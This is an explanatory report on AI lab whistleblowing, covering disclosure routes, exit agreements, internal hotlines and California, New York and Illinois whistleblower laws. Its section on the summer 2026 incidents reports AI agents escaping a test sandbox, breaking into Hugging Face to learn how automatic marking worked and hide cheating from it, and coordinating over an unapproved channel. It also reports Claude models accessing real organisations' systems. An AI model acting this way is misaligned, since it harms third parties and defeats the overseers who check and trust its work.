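# AI Lab Whistleblowers, Press Coverage and Government Response

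## What counts as a safety disclosure and who is involved

In November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article about arguments inside two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their newest models. In replies printed in the article, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

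A safety disclosure is any information or warning about the dangers of an AI system, or about a lab's safety practice, that an insider passes to someone outside the company. Most of the companies involved are frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others), which train the most capable general AI models. A disclosure may lead to press coverage, hearings, laws, a new company policy or the insider's dismissal, or it may have no effect.

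A leak is a disclosure of internal material without the company's permission, usually by someone who stays anonymous. In everyday speech, a whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, but in law the word applies only to someone whose report meets a statute's conditions. The everyday and legal meanings differ widely in AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks that worried OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff in 2024 were not yet illegal.

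### Six forms of disclosure

Insiders have used at least six routes, and an outsider has a different reason to believe each of them.

| Form | Who speaks | To whom | What proof there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked document | Usually an unnamed employee | A reporter, sometimes a legislator | The document itself |
| Anonymous talk | Unnamed employees and people close to them | A reporter | The reporter's checks, and how many sources agree |
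| Public resignation | A named person who is leaving | Anyone who will read it | First-hand experience, and what the person gave up |
| Open letter | A group, most of them named | The public, companies, governments | The number and standing of the signers |
| Formal complaint | An employee, often through a lawyer | A regulator or other authority | Records that the authority can demand and test |
| Testimony | A named witness, often under oath | A legislature or court | Answers to questions, with penalties for lying |

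A leaked document is hard to deny, but it proves only what its text covers. When the news site Vox published OpenAI's exit papers in May 2024, nobody could dispute what the company had asked departing staff to sign, but the papers contained nothing about whether any model was dangerous.

People who talk to a reporter anonymously can describe current models, since many of them still work on those models, but readers can check little of what they say. For example, "many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Mills's sources, who included people outside the two companies as well as staff, disagreed with one another. Some thought the problem of controlling the new models was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones altogether.

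People who resign publicly put their names to a warning and give up a salary to make it, but their inside knowledge ends on their last day. Such resignations are no longer rare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology by June 2025. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described more departures, at OpenAI and Anthropic, within a single week of February 2026. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 and gave his reasons two weeks later, prompted by the resignation of another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. His *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) relies on his own experience and judgement and reveals no internal papers. He writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of what they are building,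 and he names one, his former manager Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. The fears of well-informed people are some evidence about the danger, but a test result would be better.

Some sceptics discount even these warnings. AI companies have themselves talked up the threat their technology poses, and some sceptics see this as a way of making the products seem all-powerful, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). That charge is easier to make against a chief executive than against someone who has just quit, although a former employee may still own shares.

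Open letters sacrifice detail to gain more signers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, lawsuits or other punishment for speaking. They argued that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, instead asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put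 the number of signatures at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. An open letter therefore need not set staff against their employer, and signing one that the employer likes takes much less courage.

A formal complaint goes to an authority that can demand the records behind it. OpenAI insiders made one in July 2024, when they asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, to investigate the company's confidentiality agreements. A lawsuit is similar. According to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued it, alleging that it fired him after he raised safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. The court in such a case has to judge the dismissal, and it might examine the chatbot's safety only as far as the dismissal depends on it. Testimony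 is the most exposed form of disclosure, because the witness has to answer questions. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024.

### Why outsiders depend on insiders

At any given moment, nobody outside the lab can use the most capable models, and the public learns of them, if at all, through their results. Mills gives the example of an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Any mathematician can read the proof, but only the company knows how the same model behaves in safety tests.

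Labs usually publish safety results when they release a model, so the results leave out models kept for internal use and may leave out what labs do with a model before its release. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) covers a briefing in Washington at which Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan added that the published tests may not represent how the labs have actually used a model, and called this "potentially a factor" in some accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that labs sometimes run models internally without the usual safeguards.

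Disagreement among staff is even harder to see from outside. Several employees of frontier labs told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. A company writes its own safety report, and readers cannot tell which researchers objected to the conclusions or how strongly.

Benton goes further than Chan. He calls the frontier "invisible to everyone outside the companies" and thinks a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wrote this when he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, so he had a professional stake in the case for outside checks. "Invisible" overstates things a little, since labs do sometimes publish bad news about themselves, as two did in the summer of 2026.

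### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nine days later Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. These were official statements, so they fall outside the definition of a safety disclosure, but the people who spoke out that autumn repeatedly referred to them.

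OpenAI had given a difficult computer security test to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also available to the public, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had never meant to release the prototype and had deliberately left off the safeguards it puts on public products, to measure the models' full capabilities. The models were not supposed to have open access to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that they gained access anyway and then got into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

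OpenAI published the dates a month later in a 37-page report, which *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarised. Activity leading up to the attack began in May. The main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised no alert until 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that the intruder was its own models. OpenAI therefore did not know of the break-in for about a week, and an employee could hardly have reported it during that time. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

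OpenAI also brought in two outside evaluators (independent organisations that test a lab's models or safety practice), METR and Redwood Research. They identified 1,200 agents (AI models working through tasks on their own) that had exchanged 70,000 messages over a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers to the exam, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could hide the cheating from it. This corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models were after the answers.

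That correction is a good argument for letting outsiders review incidents, though OpenAI set the terms of this review. It asked the evaluators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. METR thanked the company and called this an excellent precedent. OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the models. METR has asked for more than it got in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of leading developers' agents defying what users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results, and that it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with access to the models and the training data.

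Anthropic's case was smaller. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's staff to search 141,006 of their own test runs, and they found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributed this mostly to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, and Claude took the real systems for part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. The public would probably never have heard of the incidents if Anthropic had not searched for them and published what it found. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed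 another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months.

Most of the warnings of 2026 concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop, and the people who give these warnings can now cite Hugging Face in support. Earlier disputes between AI researchers and their employers were about other issues. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper dealt with harms from existing systems, such as biased output, energy use, and fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, worried more about the system itself than about anyone it might hurt. He told The Washington Post in June 2022 that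 Google's conversational system LaMDA was sentient, and the company dismissed him the following month.

### The people and the stages

Employees make the disclosures, and what they know depends on their role. A safety researcher may see test results that an engineer on a product team never does. The lab is the subject of the disclosure and usually also holds the evidence needed to confirm or refute it. Outside evaluators see some of that evidence by agreement with the lab. Reporters decide whether a claim has enough support to print. Legislators can hold hearings, send public letters and pass laws. Government agencies can investigate, but only where the law gives them the power.

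Other people advise the employees. Koch (2026), who is one of these advisers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals that autumn expose the risks of letting labs supervise themselves. This is an advocate's interpretation of a disputed event. The roles also overlap, as when Benton went from a lab to an evaluator within weeks.

From the first worry to a change in practice there are roughly seven stages, and a disclosure can stop at any of them.

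1. Someone inside the company notices a danger. Monitoring may miss it, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, or only a small team may have access to the evidence.
2. That person raises it with colleagues or managers. The company may fix the problem, which is the best reason for a disclosure to go no further. Managers may also talk the employee round, or simply let the matter drop.
3. The employee decides whether to tell an outsider. Confidentiality agreements stand in the way, and so do non-disparagement clauses, contract terms that forbid a present or former employee to criticise the company. Fear of retaliation works without any contract. If staff have seen the company punish a colleague for speaking, others may keep quiet, which is known as a chilling effect.
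4. A reporter, evaluator, legislator or agency checks the claim. A careful reporter may not print it without a document or a second source, and an agency may find that it has no authority over the matter.
5. The public hears of it. Other news can crowd the story out, and readers may take the warning for marketing.
6. Legislators and officials respond. A hearing can end without a bill, a bill can die in committee, and a government can decide that voluntary promises from the labs are enough.
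7. The company changes what it does. It can also deny the claim, or make a promise that nobody outside can verify.

Few disclosures go through all seven in order. Benton published on his own website without a reporter, and a formal complaint can reach an agency without the public hearing of it. Sometimes press coverage alone is enough. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, while the law offered him little protection.

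## What keeps a safety concern inside a lab

Kokotajlo said his OpenAI shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Other people leaving the company signed the promise he refused to sign. Employees also have reasons besides money to keep quiet. Nearly all have signed contracts that limit what they may tell outsiders, and some need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. Many also like their colleagues and think they can do more good by staying at the lab.

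### Contracts

Staff sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, which forbids them to pass on non-public information and usually stays in force after they leave. At a lab, it covers the design of a model, but also a bad test result or an argument between managers about a launch date. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. The company also counts taking documents out of its computer systems as theft, unless the law protects the employee who does so.

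Employees can't always tell what breaks such a rule. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team (the group working on how to control AI systems smarter than people), for allegedly leaking information. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. He said he sent the memo to members of the board after a serious security incident, which angered the company's leaders and led to a formal warning. According to Aschenbrenner, the alleged leak was a separate document of ideas about safety preparations, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had checked it for sensitive material first and that colleagues often shared documents this way.

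OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. Outsiders have not seen the document, so they cannot tell who is right. Either way, a colleague watching the case could conclude that asking for comments might later count as leaking.

A non-disparagement clause restricts opinions as well as information. Former employees who call their old company reckless can break the clause even if they cite only published documents. Meta has enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who wrote a memoir about her time there. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade the labs for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. Each breach could cost her $50,000.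 Her case is not about the safety of AI models, but it is relevant to any Meta researcher with a safety concern.

### What an employee stands to lose

Labs pay much of their staff's income in equity, meaning shares or similar rights. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity, based on self-reported figures. Equity normally vests over several years, so employees earn it in instalments and give up the unvested part when they leave. Vested shares belong to the employee, at least in principle, but they are hard to sell while the company is private because the company decides when staff may sell and who may take part.

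A hypothetical engineer earns $560,000 a year, half of it in cash. When she joined, she received 40,000 shares worth $28 each, with 10,000 vesting every year. Three years later, the price is $84. She has sold 5,000 shares in a sale the company arranged, so she holds 25,000 vested shares worth $2.1 million and 10,000 unvested shares worth $840,000. She also has $300,000 in savings. She tells a reporter about a failed safety test, the company dismisses her, and she takes six months to find another job. Before tax, her losses depend mainly on what the company can do with her vested shares.

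| What the company does with her vested shares | Unvested shares | Six months' cash pay | Vested shares | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | $840,000 | $140,000 | $0 | $980,000 |
| Bars her from future sales, which halves their value to her | $840,000 | $140,000 | $1,050,000 | $2,030,000 |
| Cancels them | $840,000 | $140,000 | $2,100,000 | $3,080,000 |

An engineer who resigns loses her unvested shares whether or not she criticizes the company. Once she has decided to leave, she risks only her vested shares by criticizing it, which is why exit terms matter so much. Suppose she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company would cancel her vested shares. Her expected loss is $210,000, but if the company did cancel them, she would lose seven-eighths of everything she owns. Few people would take that risk, so a company can deter critics with a clause that it never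 uses.

The lab's success increases this financial pressure. At the original share price, her vested shares would be worth $700,000, a third of what she now has at stake. The pressure eases once employees have been able to sell, so someone who sold shares early in a boom may be freer to speak than a new recruit.

Workers on visas face a further risk that money cannot offset. Ganz and Koch point out that many of the industry's workers in the United States are not citizens and may lose the right to stay if they are dismissed. People on the common H-1B work visa generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave. A claim against a former employer takes far longer and is hard to pursue from another country.

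### Loyalty and the argument for staying

A disclosure can embarrass colleagues who had no part in the problem and may halt work they believe in. The employee may also doubt her judgement, since people she respects have seen the same evidence and carried on. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and proper debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is sensible advice in most workplaces, but it also gives a worried employee another reason to wait.

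Employees may also stay to keep their influence. A safety researcher who resigns can no longer run tests or object to the next launch, and the replacement may worry less. This argument is sometimes right, because companies do fix problems when their own staff complain. But it can justify staying however bad things get, unless the employee decides beforehand what would make her leave. An employee with $2 million in unsold shares also has a financial reason to believe it.

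Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher who testified in the Senate, spent three years on the company's alignment and superalignment teams before resigning in February 2024. He writes that he sometimes dreamed then about what would have happened if he had been a nuclear physicist. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, left in May 2024 and wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. The public learned of the disagreement only when he resigned.

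### OpenAI's exit agreements

Leike's departure drew attention to how little former OpenAI staff usually said in public. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), a Vox article published on 17 May 2024, attributed this silence to the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. Piper had seen the agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who declined to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, Piper reported in a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) reproduced the same day.

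Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He accepted that the provision should never have been in OpenAI's documents and said he had not known about it.

Within days Piper published a second article, this time with the documents. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post, sets extracts from both articles beside Altman's reply. In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign long and complicated papers. Other documents, signed by Altman, gave the company broad power over employees' equity. His signature does not prove that he knew about these terms, since executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. But he would be responsible for them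 even if he had not read them, because they governed his staff's most valuable possession.

OpenAI then told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement. It said it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. Some observers noticed that OpenAI had not clearly said it was writing to everyone. Anyone it missed would still be bound by the promise and could hardly complain in public. The change was still real, and Piper's reporting seems the most likely cause, since it came less than a week after her first article and addressed the terms she had exposed.

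The signers of the June letter wanted more than the end of one clause. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, they asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
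3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had by then conceded most of the first principle. The fourth was the most radical because it would let employees publish confidential material, though the signers accepted that employees should first try a proper anonymous process once one existed.

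According to VentureBeat, eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI researchers. The four who still worked there withheld their names. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing the company of recklessness without offering many details. That was fair, but the signers' complaint was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details. Their letter shifted the debate from OpenAI's exit agreements to rules across the industry. In July 2024 Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

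That same month the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarises a Washington Post report, describes a letter to the agency from insiders. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and that the agreements made staff give up their right to government whistleblower rewards. This was a more serious charge than Piper's, because it accused OpenAI of breaking federal law. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop anyone from going to a regulator.

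Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman on 22 July, asking among other things whether OpenAI would refrain from enforcing its permanent non-disparagement agreements. Senator Charles Grassley wrote on 1 August about agreements that might discourage staff from talking to regulators. At about the same time, Altman announced that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with its right to cancel vested equity. This added little to the May concessions, but OpenAI had now made the promise to the public and Congress, not just in messages to former staff.

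The earlier steps had mostly concerned the right to make safety claims. At the Senate hearing on 17 September, Saunders put a specific claim on the public record, with the kind of detail that Platformer had found missing in June. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

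OpenAI (2024) published its internal policy on raising concerns in October, five months after Piper's first article. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the question of how much of this was public relations, given the earlier row. By then OpenAI had faced reporters, former staff, several senators and a complaint to a regulator, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered most.

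### The companies' case for confidentiality

OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism but kept its confidentiality agreements. In a statement accompanying its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret, and adds that its technology has implications for US national security. A lab's most sensitive possession is its model weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Information about security can be dangerous too. If Saunders had described those weaknesses in public before they were fixed, he might have helped somebody exploit them.

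Labs can also argue that secrecy makes internal debate more honest. Researchers who expect their messages to appear in a newspaper will write fewer of them, and safety work depends on people recording doubts before they can prove anything. A leak that exposes one bad decision may lead many employees to discuss the next one by phone, leaving no written record. Critics tend to give this argument less weight than it deserves.

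None of these reasons requires a lifelong ban on criticism. An ex-employee who relied on OpenAI's public announcements to say in 2024 that it was moving too fast would not have revealed any designs or weights. Knowing that the exit agreement existed would have helped job applicants decide whether to work there, but it gave the company's rivals no advantage. OpenAI has operated for more than two years without the standard clause, which suggests that it never needed one to protect its secrets.

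In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. He defines trade secrets as information that another organisation could use to copy a system, reducing the company's competitive advantage. Confidential information is anything non-public, including internal discussions and facts about safety systems that would not help a competitor. A failed safety test may well be confidential without being a trade secret, and a company that treats the two alike can hide the failure by claiming to protect its trade secrets.

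Saunders's distinction is sound, but someone has to apply it, often quickly and without legal training. For example, a test result may reveal what a new model can do, which competitors would like to know. The campaigners Ganz and Koch want the law to override confidentiality agreements when an employee reports to an authority, but they advise against asking for the same protection for public disclosure, which they say would be unprecedented in the United States. OpenAI tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority and need not notify the company first. Most of the remaining dispute is therefore about disclosure to the press and the public.

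### Hotlines and published policies

The four largest Western labs all now have some formal way to raise a concern internally. OpenAI's anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, dates from April 2024, a month before the Vox article. The Future of Life Institute published the fullest comparison of company policies in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. It scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria.

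| Lab | What outsiders can read | Score | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its own safety rules; its general whistleblowing policy is internal | 5.7 | No deadline for answering a report |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | Outsiders cannot read the detailed policies |
| OpenAI | A full policy covering misconduct and AI safety | 5.4 | Safety concerns do not get a formal investigation |
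| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | No stated exception for safety reports in non-disparagement agreements |

The first three scores are too close to support a ranking, and they depend partly on the companies' own questionnaire answers. Google DeepMind scores slightly above OpenAI even though OpenAI, unlike Google DeepMind, has published its policy in full. In the institute's previous survey, Future of Life Institute (2025), Google called its policy public because its code of conduct was public.

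Under OpenAI's policy, staff can report suspected misconduct to a manager, to the human resources, legal or compliance departments, or to the Integrity Line. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Investigators collect documents and interview the people involved.

OpenAI reviews an employee's concern about a model's safety rather than investigating it as it would a report of a false expense claim. A reason for the difference is that people can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe. The compliance team discusses the concern with experts, mainly to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it may conclude that the right people are already handling the decision. OpenAI states that this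 process is not a formal investigation and warns that some employees will remain dissatisfied.

Whether OpenAI staff can report directly to the board is unclear. OpenAI told the institute that they could report to a board member or committee, but the policy does not list the board as a channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is the non-profit that Koch runs to support insiders. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no way for a whistleblower who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or go directly to the safety committee. AIWI still judged the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published, and found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. OpenAI said it had started the revision before AIWI sent them.

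Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees can report anonymously through an outside firm's software, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held that post when the policy came out. A report about the officer goes to the president. Sending reports to senior executives may deter employees whose complaint is about the leadership as a whole. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

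Meta makes its whistleblower policy available to staff but has published only a summary. It told the institute that it was developing a separate process for catastrophic risks, in which anonymous reports would ultimately go to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

Little is known about whether employees are aware of these channels or trust them. AIWI says many learn of their company's system too late, but gives no figure. The institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it cites no lab that has published one. It gave all nine companies in its index zero for measuring how well their systems work. Anthropic has come closest to an audit. It has promised internal and external reviews of its system, and it informally gave METR some information about how much staff use it. All this evidence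 predates OpenAI's dismissals of autumn 2026, which may have changed what employees think.

AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission data from other industries in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. Since most whistleblowers start inside the company, most retaliation victims would be expected to have done so too. An employer also cannot punish an anonymous report to a regulator that it never hears about. The gap between the two figures still suggests that internal reporting carries a risk of its own, and AIWI advises people with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer first.

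Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate does not by itself give employees a right they can enforce in court. An employee who loses her job after using a hotline will usually need a statute to challenge the dismissal.

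## What the law protects when an employee speaks out

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed many separate protections for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud or breaches of aviation safety rules. These laws rarely cover warnings about AI, because most of the conduct that creates the risks is still legal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that one federal statute protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a rule, but it covers only government employees.

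State law fills part of the gap. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. The section does not protect contractors or anyone who warns of a danger that breaks no law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

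Protection also depends on who receives the report. American statutes protect employees who report to managers and authorities, but rarely those who give the same facts to a newspaper. Talking to a reporter is not usually a crime, but the company can dismiss an employee for it and sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the Act covers what these companies must publish and which incidents they must report to the state. Its last part adds whistleblower protections to the California Labor Code.

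The California Legislature gave the strongest protections to "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to judge, control or respond to the risk of a critical safety incident. A covered employee can report that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities, even if lawful, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof.

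A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision;
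3. evading the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some serious dangers. A model that might kill 49 people falls below the threshold. So does one that might kill 300 people in 30 separate accidents, since no single incident would be large enough. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a cyberattack a model carries out on a person's instructions would not count under the second heading, however much damage it did.

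The employee can report to the state attorney general, "a federal authority", a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The company may not make or enforce a contract that prevents such a report, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement cannot block it.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Courts do not attach a number to that standard, but suppose it means about 75%. If a judge thinks it 60% likely that the report contributed to the employee's dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway, the employee should win.

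A court can also grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to. Such an order is especially useful in the AI industry, where a year's delay can make a warning obsolete. An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the California Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, while other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer $1 million each. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum retaliation fine is less than 0.002% of its annual revenue.

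Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused in the report. An employee may use this channel if she believes her report in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed her.

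It is unclear who counts as a covered employee, and a court may have to decide. The theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading might include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

SB 53 also helps other employees, because it made more conduct illegal. A large developer now breaks California law if it ignores its own published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. Any employee with reasonable cause to suspect either violation can report it under section 1102.5. This is probably the most useful part of the Act for staff outside the safety teams, since a failure to follow a published framework is easier to document than a catastrophic risk.

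SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not protect contractors or the staff of outside evaluators. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes had narrowed who was eligible. The omission of contractors is serious because labs often hire them to attack their models in search of weaknesses.

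### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, incident reports and penalties, but none on employees. An earlier draft protected employees, but legislators removed that part during amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

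Under the final text of the Act, any member of the public, including an employee, can report a critical safety incident to a new state office. But the Act would not stop an employer from dismissing an employee who does so.

She could still rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law. Since 2022 it has protected current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who tell a supervisor or a public body about an employer's activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The statute counts Congress as a public body. Before going outside the company, they must normally make a good-faith effort to alert a supervisor, with exceptions such as imminent danger. The loss of the RAISE provisions therefore matters less than it would in a state with a weaker general law.

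Illinois included employee protection in SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* follows California's wording closely and adds the state agency that administers the Act to the list of recipients for employees' reports. However, it omits California's rules on the burden of proof, lawyers' fees and temporary court orders. The Act also does not give individuals a right to sue over violations.

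Employees may do better under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which has no 50-death threshold and already protects a good-faith report to a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as an exception to the rule that state laws limit protection to reports of lawbreaking, but Illinois is another.

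SB 315 adds a clause to that general law barring employers from retaliating against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI Act. The clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so read literally, it protects an employee who tells a newspaper. A court might read it more narrowly, since most of the neighbouring clauses name a recipient.

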